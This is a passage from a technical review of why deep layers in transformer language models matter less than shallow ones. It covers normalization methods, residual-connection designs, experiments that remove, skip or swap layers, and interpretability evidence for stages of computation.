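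Figliolia and Millidge doubt that later layers can fully compensate by making longer updates. Weight decay penalizes the larger weights that such updates require. Normalization also removes the stream's length from a layer's input, so the layer can match that length only on average. When they grouped hidden states that pointed in similar directions, the norms within a group commonly varied by 20 to 30 percent on either side of the average. Updates therefore turn some tokens' hidden states more than others, but this doesn't explain why the turns would be smaller on average in deep layers.

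### Pre-norm, post-norm and BERT

Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, blame pre-norm for weak deep layers. For a pre-norm sublayer $F$, they show that the derivative of the output with respect to the input is approximately

$$I + \frac{1}{\sigma} J_F$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the hidden state's entries, and $J_F$ describes how the sublayer's output responds to its normalized input. As the hidden state gets longer, $\sigma$ grows and the second term shrinks, unless $J_F$ grows too. The equal-layers baseline makes the same point about updates.

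They also found smaller gradients in the deep layers of a pre-norm model at the start of training. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they trained with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a layer with small gradients can still learn at a normal rate.

Post-norm should produce the opposite pattern. It rescales the stream after every addition, so late updates aren't added to a longer stream. But the rescaling also shrinks everything that earlier layers added. If each update is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, earlier contributions shrink by about 11 percent at each step. After ten steps, an early update has about a third of its original length.

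Li and colleagues trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied normalization. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed individually with hardly any effect on ARC-Easy accuracy. In the post-norm model, removing any one of the first eight layers did little damage, but the last three were critical. Measured by angular distance, the most similar layers were near the output in the pre-norm model and near the input in the post-norm model.

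This is the clearest evidence that the importance of shallow layers depends on architecture. The two models also had almost equal perplexities, 26.78 for pre-norm and 26.95 for post-norm, so the pre-norm model's weak deep layers didn't put it at a disadvantage. But the evidence comes from one pair of small models, and post-norm training failed at 250 million parameters and above.

BERT-Large, a 24-layer post-norm model that Google released in 2018, shows a similar pattern at a larger size. Its first 12 layers change the hidden state less than its last 12. Removing an early layer also does less damage on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, than removing a later one, and removing layer 2 or 3 slightly improves the score. These results show that shallow layers aren't always the most important. They aren't enough on their own to establish that normalization is the cause, because BERT differs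 from Llama in other ways, such as being trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

Mix-LN uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. Li and colleagues hoped this would strengthen the deep layers without making training unstable. Mix-LN lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18 in a model with 1 billion parameters.

### The curse of depth and LayerNorm Scaling

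Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, extend the argument about derivatives to the whole stack. They assume that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed, and derive this formula for the variance of the hidden state's entries:

$$\sigma_l^2 = \sigma_1^2\,\Theta\!\left(\prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)\right)$$

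Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". They conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, their upper bound on the gradient through the whole stack stays constant however many layers are added. They infer that very deep layers act almost like the identity, passing their input on nearly unchanged.

The theory supports a gradual weakening better than this extreme case. The paper's abstract describes the variance's growth as exponential, but the formula implies slower growth. Each factor turns $\sigma^2$ into $\sigma^2 + \sigma$, which adds about 1/2 to $\sigma$, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth. Exponential growth would keep the update ratio from approaching zero, for the same reason as in Heimersheim and Turner's bound.

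Their evidence that the variance grows is more convincing than their evidence about the consequences. In a 12-layer pre-norm model, the variance in the deep layers rose sharply after about 2,000 training steps and reached 175 in the last layer. Starting with smaller weights didn't prevent this, so the growth must come from training as well as from the initial design. They tested the consequences by removing layers one at a time from DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 13B, and found that many layers after the 18th could be removed with little loss on MMLU. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and Song and colleagues found that such exams can understate the importance of deep layers compared with tests that require written answers.

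*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares pre-norm models of the same width but different depths. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, as the baseline predicts, and their layers were less effective and more interchangeable.

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalized input of every sublayer in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, counting from 1. It adds no parameters, and in the 12-layer model it kept the variance below about 25. The table gives perplexities after training:

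| Parameters | Pre-norm | Mix-LN | LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 26.07 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 21.39 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | Failed | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | Failed | 15.71 |

Sun and colleagues attribute Mix-LN's failures to the instability of its post-norm layers. Their 1-billion-parameter run was twice as long as the one in which Li and colleagues found an improvement. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

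It's less clear that LayerNorm Scaling works by strengthening the deep layers. If a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the method should initially weaken them. In the equal-layers baseline, it would lower the update ratio from 0.5 to 0.31 after 4 layers and from 0.2 to 0.10 after 25. The method makes the stream smaller by slowing its growth, but it shrinks the later updates by a larger factor. Any strengthening of the deep layers must therefore come from how the model learns.

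The evidence is mixed on whether LayerNorm Scaling helps a model use more of its depth. Sun and colleagues found that, in a 130-million-parameter model with LayerNorm Scaling, the damage from removing a layer varied less from layer to layer. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* (2025) reports no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its depth. Interventions on later layers had even smaller downstream effects than in the standard model, which suggests that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated computation in the earlier layers.

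The same paper found that models did use their depth more when they started training with fewer layers and gained more along the way. This held for models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and also for models with LayerNorm Scaling. Training can therefore make a model's deep layers more useful without changing its final architecture.

### Keeping the norm growth

In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) argue that norm growth isn't a defect. They examined the normalization gains of 16 models and found that the gains before the MLPs usually grow with depth and gradually change direction. In Llama 2 7B, about 99 percent of the entries follow nearly the same curve across the layers. They interpret this as a code for depth, comparable to the codes that mark a token's position in a text.

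The pattern appears in some models, but Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 7B don't show it clearly, and neither do the gains before attention. The interpretation is also doubtful, because each layer already has its own weights and it's unclear what would use such a code. Gains may instead grow because later layers need larger updates to have the same effect on a residual stream with a larger norm.

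Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces the separate gains with shared vectors. It rotates each vector by an amount that depends on depth and multiplies it by

$$e^{\alpha}(l+1)^{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned. The method scales both the input and the output of each sublayer. All the $\beta$ values start at −0.5, so at first the inputs shrink with depth as they do under LayerNorm Scaling. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, training kept the inputs small but made $\beta$ positive for the outputs. By the last layer, the output multiplier was 6 to 25 times as large as in the first. The residual stream ended with 4 times the variance of the pre-norm model's and 14 times that of the model with LayerNorm Scaling.

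LayerRoPE nevertheless had the lowest loss of the five methods compared at every size. It matched the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. At 6.7 billion parameters, with a shorter training run, the losses were 2.545 for pre-norm, 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.377 for LayerRoPE.

Srivastava and Kanan also trained very narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. With LayerRoPE, the loss kept falling until almost 512 layers. Pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers, and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, even when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth.

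These results are strong evidence that a large hidden-state norm is not the problem in itself. They fit the baseline well, since a larger norm does no harm if the updates grow with it. They don't show that norm growth encodes depth. In one test, scaling the gains without rotating them gave about 80 percent of the improvement, so most of the benefit probably comes from controlling the size of inputs and outputs.

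The learned gains may also explain why LayerNorm Scaling does little for deep layers. In a 24-layer model, the method multiplies the last layer's normalized input by about 0.20, but the learned gains largely reversed this reduction. With both factors combined, the scale at the attention inputs never fell below about 0.75 of its value in the first layer.

Weight decay can't explain why the pre-norm models did worse in this comparison, because Srivastava and Kanan trained without it. It may still weaken deep layers in models trained with weight decay, as is usual.

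### Making every turn independent of the norm

Figliolia and Millidge tackle the size of the turn directly. Their norm-agnostic network stores the length and direction of the hidden state separately. Each layer removes the part of its output that is parallel to the stream, scales the rest to a standard length and multiplies it by a factor $g_l$ relative to the stream. The resulting turn is

$$\theta_l = \arctan(g_l)$$

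whatever the length of the stream. The factor is the product of a learned maximum for the layer and a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

The learned maximum starts at $1/\sqrt{l}$, so before training the network has the same built-in decline as the equal-layers baseline. Training could have preserved this decline, but the average turn ended up roughly constant across layers. This suggests that predicting text doesn't require deep layers to make smaller changes, at least in this architecture.

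The researchers also added up the turns in models with 18 to 40 layers. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the norm-agnostic models, but more slowly in the standard ones. The baseline predicts this slower growth. With equal layers, going from 18 to 40 increases the number of layers by 120 percent but the total turn by only about 60 percent.

The norm-agnostic models also predicted text better, and the advantage grew with model depth. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 51.7 percent in the 18-layer model and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent in the 40-layer model. Figliolia and Millidge didn't remove the layers one at a time, so it remains unclear whether layers that turn the hidden state equally also do equal damage when removed.

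### Residual connections that keep deep layers distinct

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, making the models deeper and narrower while keeping the total size nearly constant. For pre-norm, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. Most designs that change only the normalization, including LayerNorm Scaling, also gained little or nothing from the extra layers.

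Two designs improved steadily with depth. Hyper-connections keep four parallel residual streams per token and learn how to mix them. With this design, the loss fell from 2.729 at 16 layers to 2.699 at 32. Full attention residuals give each sublayer a learned weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. The weights add up to 1, so the input doesn't grow just because more outputs are available. With this design, the loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 over the same range.

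To see whether the deep layers had become more distinct, Wang and colleagues skipped each layer and measured how much later updates changed, using the same ratio as Csordás and colleagues. They also swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss. The table covers the last three quarters of the 32-layer models:

| Design | Skipping one layer changes a later update by more than 45% | Swapping two layers changes the loss by more than 15% |
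|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | About 1% of pairs | About 8% of pairs |
| Hyper-connections | About 7% | About 35% |
| Full attention residuals | About 16% | About 46% |

The deep layers are clearly less interchangeable in the last two designs, but the first layer is still especially important. Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy. With hyper-connections, much as in pre-norm models, removing the first layer did by far the most damage, and removing most later layers did little. With full attention residuals, both the first and the last layer were critical.

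Versions of these designs that use fewer resources or are more stable lose much of the benefit. Block attention residuals let later layers read only a few saved sums instead of every earlier output. In the 32-layer model, this left the first eight layers mostly rereading the embedding, so they couldn't build on one another's results and were less useful. Related designs are now in large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, so a ranking of layers from older pre-norm models may not apply to them.

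### Training models without some of their MLPs

Removing a layer from a trained model shows how much the model depends on it, but not whether the model could have learned to do without it. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested this by training pre-norm models from scratch with MLPs in only some of the layers. They made the remaining MLPs larger to keep the number of parameters the same, and kept attention in every layer.

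For a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, they compared three ways of putting MLPs in 28 layers. The last column shows the average relative improvement over a standard model across their tests:

| Layers with MLPs | Layers without MLPs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First 28 | Last 12 | 0.69% |
| Middle 28 | First 6 and last 6 | 1.29% |
| Last 28 | First 12 | 0.52% |

The model without MLPs in its first 12 layers did at least as well as the standard one, although removing the first or second MLP from a trained Llama 3 8B reduces its accuracy to chance. Evidently, a trained model can depend on an early MLP even if a model of similar design can learn to work without one. The differences between the three placements are small, so random variation between training runs could change their order.

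Ikeda and colleagues also estimated the importance of the MLP at each position by averaging over many such models with up to 570 million parameters. The first and last layers were less important than average. Counting from 1, the layers with above-average importance were 3 to 10 in the 12-layer models, 7 to 18 in the 24-layer models and 5 to 28 in the 40-layer models.

The study's method probably exaggerates the importance of the middle layers, because no model was trained without MLPs only there. The middle layers lost their MLPs only when at least half of all the layers did, and models with so few MLPs tended to do badly for that reason alone. The end layers also lost theirs in the models that removed the fewest MLPs, and those models often beat the standard one. The study therefore shows that MLPs near the ends are replaceable during training, but it doesn't show whether the middle ones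 are too.

### Architecture, training and the first layer

Architecture probably accounts for much of the decline in relative update size. In a pre-norm model, the decline would appear even if the layers differed only in depth, and it disappeared when Figliolia and Millidge made how far each layer turns the hidden state independent of the hidden state's norm. Training determines how closely a real model follows $1/\sqrt{l}$, because it can lengthen the later updates or align them with the residual stream. No experiment has measured the two contributions separately in a large model. That would require training the same model with different normalization, weight decay and depth schedules, and recording both update lengths and update ratios.

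The damage from removing the first layer needs another explanation, because a larger hidden-state norm can't explain why one early layer matters far more than the next. The damage also remains large in models with hyper-connections, even though their deep layers are more distinct. Ikeda and colleagues' results suggest that the model learns to depend on early MLPs. During training, the later layers adapt to whatever the early layers produce, so removing an early layer after training takes away an input they all rely on.

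## What the importance of shallow layers says about how the models compute

If later layers adapt during training to whatever the early layers produce, heavy damage from removing an early layer doesn't show what that layer computes. Some researchers have still taken the greater importance of shallow layers as a sign that they store most of a model's knowledge, and others as a sign that training leaves the deep layers underused. Deep layers might also do a different job, refining the prediction of the next token. These explanations could all be true, but each needs its own evidence.

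### Removing half of Llama 2 70B

Gromov and colleagues wanted to learn where a model stores its knowledge. They reasoned that if a model can still answer questions without a layer, it doesn't need that layer's weights to store the answers. They deleted the block of layers whose input and output were closest in angular distance, then fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens from C4 to help it adjust to the missing layers.

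Llama 2 70B has 80 layers. Its MMLU accuracy hardly changed until Gromov and colleagues had removed between 40 and 50 percent of them, and then it fell abruptly to the level of guessing. BoolQ accuracy followed much the same pattern. MMLU accuracy collapsed in Mistral 7B after it lost about 35 percent of its layers, in Phi-2 after 25 percent and in the Qwen models after 20 percent.

After fine-tuning, the loss on next-token prediction rose slowly as more layers were removed, and it didn't jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80 percent of the layers were gone.

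The results may mean that pretraining fails to make good use of the weights in the deep layers, or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. In either case, the deep layers must do something, because removing them raises the loss. Gromov and colleagues considered that deep layers might help with reasoning, or might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before its answer.

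To separate these explanations, Gromov and colleagues let Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a range of removals, which counts against the idea that long answers are the problem. Removing any layers immediately lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so long answers can't explain its decline either. The researchers take this as initial evidence that deep layers help with reasoning.

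The MMLU evidence is weak because the intact model scored only about 43 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69 percent when it didn't. That put it 18 points above guessing instead of 44, which makes the test less sensitive to damage. The HellaSwag result also depends on which layers are missing, since Hinostroza and colleagues removed 22 percent of Llama 3 8B's layers with little loss on that test.

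### Why surviving removal doesn't locate knowledge

The experiment shows that the remaining layers contain enough information to answer most of the questions the intact model could answer. Fine-tuning can't have added much of that information, because it used 328 million tokens, less than 0.02 percent of the 2 trillion Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. But the deleted layers may have contained the same information.

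Suppose a model stores a fact in layer 20 and again in layer 60. The model can still recall the fact if we delete layer 60, but it may fail if we delete layer 20, because layer 60 still contains the fact but now receives an unfamiliar input. Someone who saw only these two results would conclude that the fact is stored only in layer 20.

Gromov and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect this asymmetry, which is that deleting a layer changes the input of every layer after it. In an 80-layer model, deleting layer 5 affects 74 later layers, while deleting layer 70 affects nine. Shallow layers would therefore probably look more important even if all 80 stored the same amount of knowledge. Cornerstone layers are the extreme case. Llama 3 8B does no better than guessing without its first MLP, but this doesn't show that the MLP stores everything the model knows.

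A collapse in accuracy doesn't show where a model stores knowledge either. The Llama 3.1 8B that Lu and colleagues pruned with the Taylor ranking did badly on MMLU after one kind of fine-tuning and well after another, so it still had the knowledge. Gromov and colleagues describe the sudden drop on MMLU as the point where the model loses essential knowledge, but the steady loss on C4 suggests that the collapse in Llama 2 70B may instead be a failure to choose among the options.

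It's also unclear which layers count as "shallow" here. A Llama 2 70B that has lost half its layers still has about 40, including many near the middle of the original stack. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of editing models' factual knowledge, which suggest that MLPs in the middle layers store it. Gromov and colleagues list as an open question whether models store knowledge in shallow layers, in middle layers or throughout the network. Their method can't answer this because it can only identify sets of layers that are enough for a given test.

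### A change in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues studied both what layers do in an intact model and what happens without them. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which also has 80 layers, and ten random examples from GSM8K. They repeated many of them on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen3, and the version published at NeurIPS in 2025 adds the OLMo 2 family.

The update ratio was fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B and then dropped sharply, with the largest drop in attention. Depth alone wouldn't produce such a sharp drop. If every layer added an update of the same length, at right angles to all the others, the ratio would fall by only about 2.5 percent between layers 39 and 41.

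The direction of the updates changed at the same place. The cosine similarity between update and input was near zero at the start, mostly positive for the next few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It became positive again around the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as the model first gathering context from nearby tokens, then strengthening features, then erasing many of them, and finally strengthening the remaining ones in its second half.

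The logit lens shows more directly what the second half of the model does. As in the test by Shi and colleagues, it applies the output matrix to the hidden state after each layer to get an early prediction. Csordás and colleagues compared these predictions with the final one. From about the middle of the model, the early and final distributions became much more similar, and their five most likely tokens overlapped more and more.

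This fits the idea that the second half refines a prediction. But a hidden state in the first half could already contain the answer in a form that the output matrix doesn't turn into the right token, and the logit lens would miss it.

### Effects on current and future tokens

The skipping experiments test more directly what a layer is for. Besides the relative change in later layers' updates, Csordás and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions as

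$$\lVert y - \bar y \rVert$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the lists of token probabilities with and without the layer. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and skipping a layer reverses them, the change is 1.13. The largest possible value is 1.41.

They measured both effects over all tokens and then only over future tokens, meaning those after the point where the skipping stopped. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

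| What they measured | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of later layers, all tokens | Large change | Smaller change |
| Updates of later layers, future tokens only | Large change | Almost no change, except for a few layers near the output |
| Predictions, all tokens | Large change | About equally large change |
| Predictions, future tokens only | Large change | Small change |

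The third row appears only in the appendix. Deep layers make small updates, and what they compute has little effect on later tokens, but they are as important as shallow layers for predicting the current token. The main text also includes this finding, along with the conclusion that the deep layers do important work that is largely independent from one layer to the next.

According to the paper's abstract, skipping deep layers has "a much smaller effect on future computations and output predictions". This is true of predictions for future tokens, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that deep layers have little effect on any prediction. The NeurIPS version has the same wording.

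The appendix result has its own weakness, because the plots show the maximum over all tokens and prompts. Suppose skipping layer A changes the prediction by 1 on one token out of 1,000 and by 0.01 on the rest, while skipping layer B changes it by 1 on every token. The maximum change is 1 for both layers, but the average is 0.011 for A and 1 for B. "Equally important" may therefore mean only that every layer is important for at least one token somewhere in the ten math problems.

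Using maxima makes the result for future tokens stronger, because if the largest change is small, every other change in the sample is too. The main risk is that ten math problems may not include texts in which later tokens use a deep layer's output.

Deep layers have fewer layers after them, so attention has fewer chances to copy their output to later tokens. This may partly explain their small effect on future tokens, but it would make the effect decline gradually toward the last layer, not drop sharply in the middle of the network.

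The text also stayed the same with and without the skipped layer, whereas in generation deep layers can affect later tokens through the tokens they help choose. The small effect on future tokens is therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that removing layer 23 or 35 of Qwen3 8B ruins written solutions to GSM8K problems.

Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, was an exception. Its late layers changed the hidden state more, relative to its length, than its early layers did. The early layers also seemed to work independently, without using one another's results from earlier tokens. At around layer 40, the model began to combine information across tokens, and a single layer did much of the combining. As in the other models, skipping the late layers had little effect on future predictions.

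### Whether the deep layers are underused

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models spread the same kind of computation over more layers instead of using extra depth for more complex computation. They base this partly on a comparison of easy and hard problems. To solve a problem in several steps within one pass, a model must use several layers in sequence, since later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If models work this way, they should use deep layers more for harder problems.

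To measure this, they computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is layer $l$'s effect on later layers or on predictions, measured on future tokens. The score hardly changed with the difficulty of MATH problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine in MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. Each level had 20 examples. Hu and colleagues also found that models used about the same share of their layers on HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, and that this share stayed stable as models got larger.

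However, an average position is a poor measure of how many layers a model uses. If a model uses layers 15 to 25 equally for an easy problem and layers 10 to 30 equally for a hard one, the depth score is 20 for both, although the hard problem uses almost twice as many layers. If the hard problem uses layers 10 to 25 equally instead, its score falls to 17.5, although it still uses more layers than the easy one.

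In a second test, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average hidden state that carried no information about the problem. If this changes the answer, some later layer was still using information from that token. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the Llama models, and the numbers for later steps didn't stay important into deeper layers than the numbers for earlier steps. The Qwen3 models used more of their layers, but the number they used was also about the same for every problem. The pattern was less clear for questions that required combining two facts.

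Csordás and colleagues' third line of evidence comes from comparing two models of different depths. They trained linear maps, one for every pair of layers, to predict the hidden states in Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers) from those in Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers). The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. They infer that the large model does much the same thing as the small one in smaller steps.

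This is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of models, and the measure isn't very sensitive to new computation. The measure is the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the hidden state. Suppose the larger model adds features that the smaller one lacks, and these have a tenth of the hidden state's length. A map that missed them completely would still have an error of only about 10 percent, even though those features could be what makes the larger model better at reasoning.

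Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers performed better, even after accounting for the width of the hidden state and the MLPs. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (ICML 2026) offers an explanation of how depth can help without more complex computation. It found that the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers make independent errors that partly cancel.

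A simple model shows why this would make individual layers look expendable. If $L$ layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of their estimates has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

Going from 32 to 64 layers would halve this error, but removing one of 32 would raise it by only about 3 percent. A group of layers can therefore matter a lot even if removing any one of them does almost nothing. Real layers are less independent than this, so the cancellation is probably less complete.

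The strongest evidence for underused depth concerns what a model could do if it were trained or designed differently. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth* found that models that started training with fewer layers used their depth more effectively. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, deeper models did better with hyper-connections or full attention residuals, but not with the standard pre-norm design. So the deep layers of a standard model probably do less than they could, but removing them from the trained model may still harm it.

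### Four stages of computation

Lad and colleagues explain the differences between layers by proposing that models compute in four stages. They start from two experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using text from the Pile, a large training dataset. They deleted a single layer in one experiment and swapped two neighboring layers in the other.

Unlike deletion, swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, because it keeps both layers. If the model still works, neither layer depends much on running before the other. In the middle of the models, swaps did less damage than deletions. Without any fine-tuning, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but GPT-2's predictions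 mostly stayed the same.

A related experiment ran neighboring layers side by side. Normally, if layers A and B have updates $u_A$ and $u_B$, layer B receives what A added. In the parallel version, both receive the same input:

$$h + u_A(h) + u_B(h) \quad\text{instead of}\quad h + u_A(h) + u_B\bigl(h + u_A(h)\bigr)$$

*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* reports that running pairs of neighboring layers in parallel made Llama 2 7B process text 1.19 times as fast and lowered its average benchmark accuracy by only 1.5 percent, without retraining. This suggests that many layers don't need the update from the layer just before them, though both layers still run and their combined output may be essential.

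From the deletion and swapping results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose these stages:

| Stage | Position | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join pieces of words and names | Deletion and swapping do great damage; attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features such as a word's meaning in context | Probes for word meaning improve, but early predictions remain uncertain |
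| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that favor particular tokens appear; early predictions become more certain |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens become most common; MLP outputs get longer |

Detokenization means putting back together words that a tokenizer has split into pieces. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that attends from the last piece of a long word to its earlier pieces. More generally, attention in the early layers focused on nearby tokens, and this focus weakened with depth. Csordás and colleagues caution that the weaker focus doesn't mean deep layers gather less context, because those layers may attend to tokens farther away instead.

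To test for feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about a robbery. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but the best probes were right only a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is modest evidence that the middle layers specialize in word meaning.

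The evidence for the last two stages is more specific. Some MLP neurons mainly raise the scores of a few tokens, and others mainly lower them. Neurons that raise scores became more common from about the middle of the models and peaked at roughly 85 percent of the depth, after which neurons that lower scores took their place. In one test, probes used these neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, as we would expect if many neurons contribute to the same prediction.

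The stages are a hypothesis, and their boundaries are gradual. The measurements average over many tokens, so some kinds of tokens could be processed differently. The hypothesis offers a reason why damage is greatest near the two ends. Middle layers can be easy to delete because their contributions overlap. Lad and colleagues speculate that the order of the first and last layers matters because these layers change the hidden state so much.

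### A test with family relationships

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* also tests whether harder problems use more layers, with a task whose difficulty is easier to control. The researchers generated short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". This story requires two steps, and the longest in the main test required ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to compute it in one pass.

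They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with up to 14 billion parameters. The logit lens began to favor words for family relationships about two thirds of the way through the layers. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer regardless of difficulty, but it stayed low.

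The last layers clearly changed the models' predictions, sometimes for the worse. In almost all the models, the answer became less certain near the output, as the total probability of the family words fell. Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case, with accuracy on ten-step stories reaching as much as 50 percent in the middle layers and falling to 10 percent at the end. Its final prediction was often a blank line to fill in, possibly because the prompts lacked the format used in the model's later training.

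The researchers also used patching to trace where information moved. They made a second version of each story by changing one relationship, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the model's answer. They then ran the second version again, but replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from the original story. The recovery score measures how far this restores the original answer:

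$$\text{Recovery} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right\}$$

$D$ is the original answer's score minus the new answer's score. If $D$ is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

Patching the changed word works at shallow layers, before its information has spread to other tokens, while patching the last token works at deep layers, once the information has arrived there. The model moves and combines the information in the layers in between. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word earlier. It also tended to reach the last token earlier, but the second result didn't hold in a test with more varied relationships.

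These findings conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, who found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems. The newer paper suggests that the earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. Its own results give this some support. Update ratios and cosine similarities differed only slightly and inconsistently between its easy and hard stories, even though the logit lens and patching showed differences.

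The studies also measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. The depth score measured effects on future tokens, while the family task tested how an answer forms at the current token and where its inputs come from. If deep layers mostly refine the current prediction, a measure based on future tokens would miss extra work they do on hard problems.

The new evidence has limits too. Harder stories are also longer, so information might leave a word earlier because more tokens follow it rather than because the reasoning is harder. The patching experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. The researchers describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited.

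The results were clearer when they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. After this training, the models started combining information earlier and finished later on longer stories. This is the pattern that an average such as the depth score can miss. Two kinds of training gave different results:

| | LoRA on attention only | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harder stories take more layers to combine information | Yes | Yes, with more of the model involved |
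| Correct answers to harder stories appear later | Little evidence | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Stories of 11 to 15 steps | Still accurate | Accuracy drops |
| WikiText-2 perplexity of GPT-2 Large (15.6 before training) | 15.7 | Above 1,000 |

The models that used their depth most flexibly had lost the ability to predict ordinary text. A general language model may need its early layers for jobs such as joining pieces of words, whatever the problem, which leaves fewer layers for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues' training experiments are consistent with this. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic changed little. This evidence is rough because they checked it by looking at individual examples.

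### Where to look for a mechanism

A layer's position can suggest where to start looking for a mechanism, but it can't confirm what the layer does. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) patched individual components of Llama 2 7B to find how it joins the pieces of English words, and traced the process to layer 1. Attention there passes information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines that information with the last piece's own embedding.

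If the layers are numbered from 0, as is usual, this is also the layer whose MLP creates the massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Deleting it would stop both processes, so we couldn't tell how much of the damage came from losing each one. Patching only the information about one word can separate their effects.

Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that the first half of a model is a sensible place to start looking for features that combine information from several tokens. The middle may be better for extracting the meaning of a text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean et al. (2025) found that hidden states from intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks. The second half is a better place to start studying how a model chooses between candidate tokens or becomes less confident in one. These are only starting points, since Qwen3 32B combines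 much of its information unusually late.

Leaving low-ranked layers out of the analysis to save time would be a mistake, because an average can hide a layer that does one particular job. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, Nepal and colleagues found that layer 23 was critical for arithmetic but not for trivia. Someone who studied only the first half of the model, or ranked layers by their effect on trivia, would have missed it. Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo has a low BI, but removing it does great damage.

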